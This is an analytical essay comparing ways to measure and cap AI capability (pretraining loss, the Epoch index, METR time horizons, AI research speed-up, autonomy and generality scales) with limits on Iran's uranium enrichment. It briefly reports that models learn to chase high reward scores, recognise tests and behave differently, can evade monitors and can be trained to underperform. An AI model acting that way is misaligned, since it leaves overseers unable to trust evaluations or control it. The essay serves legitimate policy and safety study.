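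The mismatch between loss and ability extends beyond these cases. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later training. In 2026 the mismatch reversed, and loss began to fall several times faster without a comparable speedup in ability scores.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the finished product, by changing the last part of pretraining or training the model partly on a different objective. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so nobody would complain. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing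 a Z, because it would give the right token a probability of zero. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but they would have more trouble with a company that had a plausible technical reason for an unusual training method.

The remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of automated training exercises, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to aim for a high score instead of doing the task properly. Kaplan offers some evidence from four models that went through later training together. In automated tests for misbehaviour, where lower is better, they scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, in order from the smallest model to the largest, Fable 5.2.

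Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Kaplan also concedes, in OpenAI's favour, that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. It isn't clear which danger is greater, but the case against using loss alone rests on the comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5 and doesn't depend on the answer.

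Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would still welcome the limit. They mainly worry that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, and that a company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. Iran could have done something similar if the 2015 deal had capped enrichment but not the stockpile. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well. They also think reinforcement learning on existing pretrained models may be enough to produce an AI researcher better than any human.

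Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track a model's ability after all training is finished, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Scores on many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method of Ho and colleagues, which predicts a model's score on a test from the model's ability and the test's difficulty:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

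The slope is how quickly scores on that test rise with ability. On a test with a slope of 1, a model scores 73 percent if its ability is one unit above the test's difficulty, 95 percent if it is three units above, and 98 percent if it is four units above.

The last step, from three units above a test to four, shows why tests become less useful as models improve. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year in the data that Ho and colleagues used, so this step would take almost two years. It would raise the score by only three points, and a few errors in the answer key could hide that gain. A test that is much too hard is no more useful, because every model scores close to zero. The index works only while someone keeps supplying tests near the level of the best models.

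Epoch AI sets the published scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in early September 2026, at 162.5 (90 percent interval 159.3 to 165.8).

Anthropic's version of the index gives the same model 169.9, well outside that interval. The two versions agree to within about two points on o3 and GPT-4.5, but they differ by more than seven on Fable 5, which is about half a year of progress. Different tests and settings may explain the gap, since Anthropic tests its own models in their best internal configuration. A legal limit of 165 would have banned Fable 5 under Anthropic's version but permitted it under the other. Governments would have to specify the tests and testing conditions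 as well as the limit.

The choice of tests also raises some models' scores relative to others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a programming test, and lower on a test that used images, than their overall ability predicted. A regulator who added programming tests would therefore move Claude models closer to the limit even though the models had not changed.

### Time horizons

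METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model usually succeeds on short tasks and fails on long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

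Models with higher index scores generally have longer time horizons. In Ho and colleagues' data, index scores accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the record was about an hour. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. At that rate, models would reach a government limit of 40 hours, a working week, about two months after the 27-hour result. They would reach a limit of one working month nine or ten months after that result.

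METR has had trouble keeping its tasks hard enough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that models had nearly exhausted its earlier set by March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the present doubling time, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had guessed the human time instead of measuring it.

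Guessing is tempting because measuring takes so much work. If METR wanted 50 month-long tasks and had three people do each one, it would need 150 months of skilled work. At a tenfold yearly gain, the new tasks might become too easy for models before anyone had finished timing them.

In November METR added much longer tasks and some with no single right answer. Models did less well on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A horizon of 27 hours therefore applies to tasks whose results are easy to check. It may overstate how well a model would choose a research direction, one of the abilities that would matter most for AI that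 improves itself.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Kaplan wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Some developers have thresholds for this, and take extra precautions if AI has raised the rate of AI progress by a certain amount above a past rate.

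The comparison needs a measure of progress, so it has the same problems as the measures above. One method is to fit a trend line to a company's best index scores and check whether new models score above it. By Anthropic's calculation, Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend in April 2026, a score the trend would have reached about five months later. Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month, was only 1 point above. Even a clear jump would not show the cause, because an unusually large training run could produce one without any help from AI.

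Anthropic also surveyed its own staff for a risk report in February 2026, but METR (2026) found that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people are poor at judging how much AI speeds up their work.

Counting output can also mislead. A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, wrote that faster coding lets them test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the research goes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding could only double the pace unless AI also helped with the other half.

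The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. The interval for that estimate runs from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If a rule took effect when the pace of improvement doubled, this estimate would be too imprecise to show whether Anthropic had reached that point.

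Other people could not check the estimate properly either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other AI developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The IAEA also keeps much of what it learns confidential, but it reported the size and enrichment of Iran's uranium stock in figures that outside analysts could use in their own calculations.

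On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its own safety policy. The policy applies whether the speed-up is observed or only expected. The company wrote in an amended filing for its stock market listing that its decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic had not concluded that its current models met the threshold.

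Acting on a forecast makes sense when waiting for proof could mean acting too late. Nuclear negotiators similarly limited Iran's centrifuges without waiting for proof that Iran had decided to build a bomb, but they wrote the limits in advance and had inspectors check compliance. Anthropic made the forecast, decided that it met the threshold and chose the response itself. A company that expected slower progress could conclude from the same evidence that the threshold had not been met.

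### Tools, narrow systems and general agents

Some people would draw the line by kind of AI rather than by level of ability. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre argues that the greatest danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He calls a system strongly autonomous if it can carry out complex, multi-step tasks without much human oversight, strongly general if it can do many things beyond its specific training, and strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best. By these definitions, a self-driving car is autonomous but not general, and GPT-4 was general but not autonomous.

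Aguirre would tighten the rules as a system gains more of the three properties. Systems strong in all three would need official approval before training. This would leave most useful tools alone, including narrow ones that far outperform people, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins. It would therefore spare benign uses much better than a limit on general computing.

It is hard to decide what counts as "strong". Aguirre describes the properties and gives examples, but he doesn't quantify any of them. For the systems he would ban outright, he relies on compute limits instead. The leading models of late 2026 can complete software tasks that take skilled people more than a day, and they work at expert level in many fields. A regulator would probably already find them strong in all three properties.

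Other researchers have tried to turn these properties into levels. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris ranked systems by how they compare with skilled adults, with steps at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, and ranked narrow and general systems separately. The team rated autonomy on a different scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an independent agent. In 2025 Kevin Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington defined five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from an operator who directs every step to an observer who only watches.

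Both groups recognised that autonomy depends partly on how people set a system up. A developer can offer a model as a chatbot that waits for each question, then connect the same model to a web browser and a bank account and let it work alone all night. An inspector who examined only the trained model would see no difference. METR's time horizon comes closest to measuring the underlying ability, because the models tested work through long tasks without help, but it doesn't show how much freedom people have given them in practice.

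Generality is a little easier to score. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed a test that divides human thinking into ten areas and gives each one a tenth of the marks. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 a little over half, with no marks for storing new long-term memories. The equal weights are a choice, and two systems with the same total could have very different strengths. The Epoch index doesn't help here, because Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three tests or fewer, so a truly narrow system would get no score.

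None of these scales has a number at which a tool becomes an agent. A line that exempted narrow systems would also miss some dangerous ones, such as a model that could only design viruses. Aguirre's distinction is more useful for deciding which systems deserve close attention than whether a particular one is legal.

### Measuring a model and measuring uranium

All of these measures track the danger more directly than training compute does. A government worried about hacking can test whether a model can hack, and better training methods will not make the result obsolete. Enrichment is a less direct measure of danger than these are, because a bomb also needs a design, other parts and a decision to build it.

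The drawback of testing capabilities directly is that the results come late. A developer can calculate how many operations a training run will use before it begins, and can forecast the loss fairly well, but it can't be sure what the model will be able to do until the model exists. By then, an employee could copy it or a thief could steal it. Inspectors in Iran, by contrast, could watch enrichment rise from 3.67 to 20 to 60 percent while the material was still short of weapon grade.

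Tests before public release come later still, because companies use their best models internally first. In November 2026, Anthropic's staff were already using an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on the company's index, 6.9 points above its best released model. Kaplan supports two remedies. The first is for outside evaluators to test models inside the company with the same access as an employee, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow. The second is for the company to wait some days before using a new model for AI research. That wait is short compared with the one-year margin in the Iran deal, but it would at least put the test before the most worrying use.

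The result also depends on who runs the test and how the model behaves during it. Uranium's enrichment is the same whoever measures it, but some models can recognise a test and may behave differently in one. A company could also deliberately train a model to do badly. Kaplan argues that this is a smaller problem for ability scores than for loss, because a company that weakened its model would lose customers, and one that faked the results would risk being caught. This is reasonable for a product on sale, but it doesn't apply to a model that a company or a government keeps to itself.

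There is also no natural place to put the limit. Index scores have risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year, and time horizons have grown smoothly from minutes to more than a day. Neither trend has anything like uranium's physical floor at 5 or 6 percent enrichment. A government could still choose a number, as Hafstad did with 20 percent, and leave it unchanged as methods improved, but it would have to keep replacing the tests and show each time that the same score on the new ones meant the same danger.
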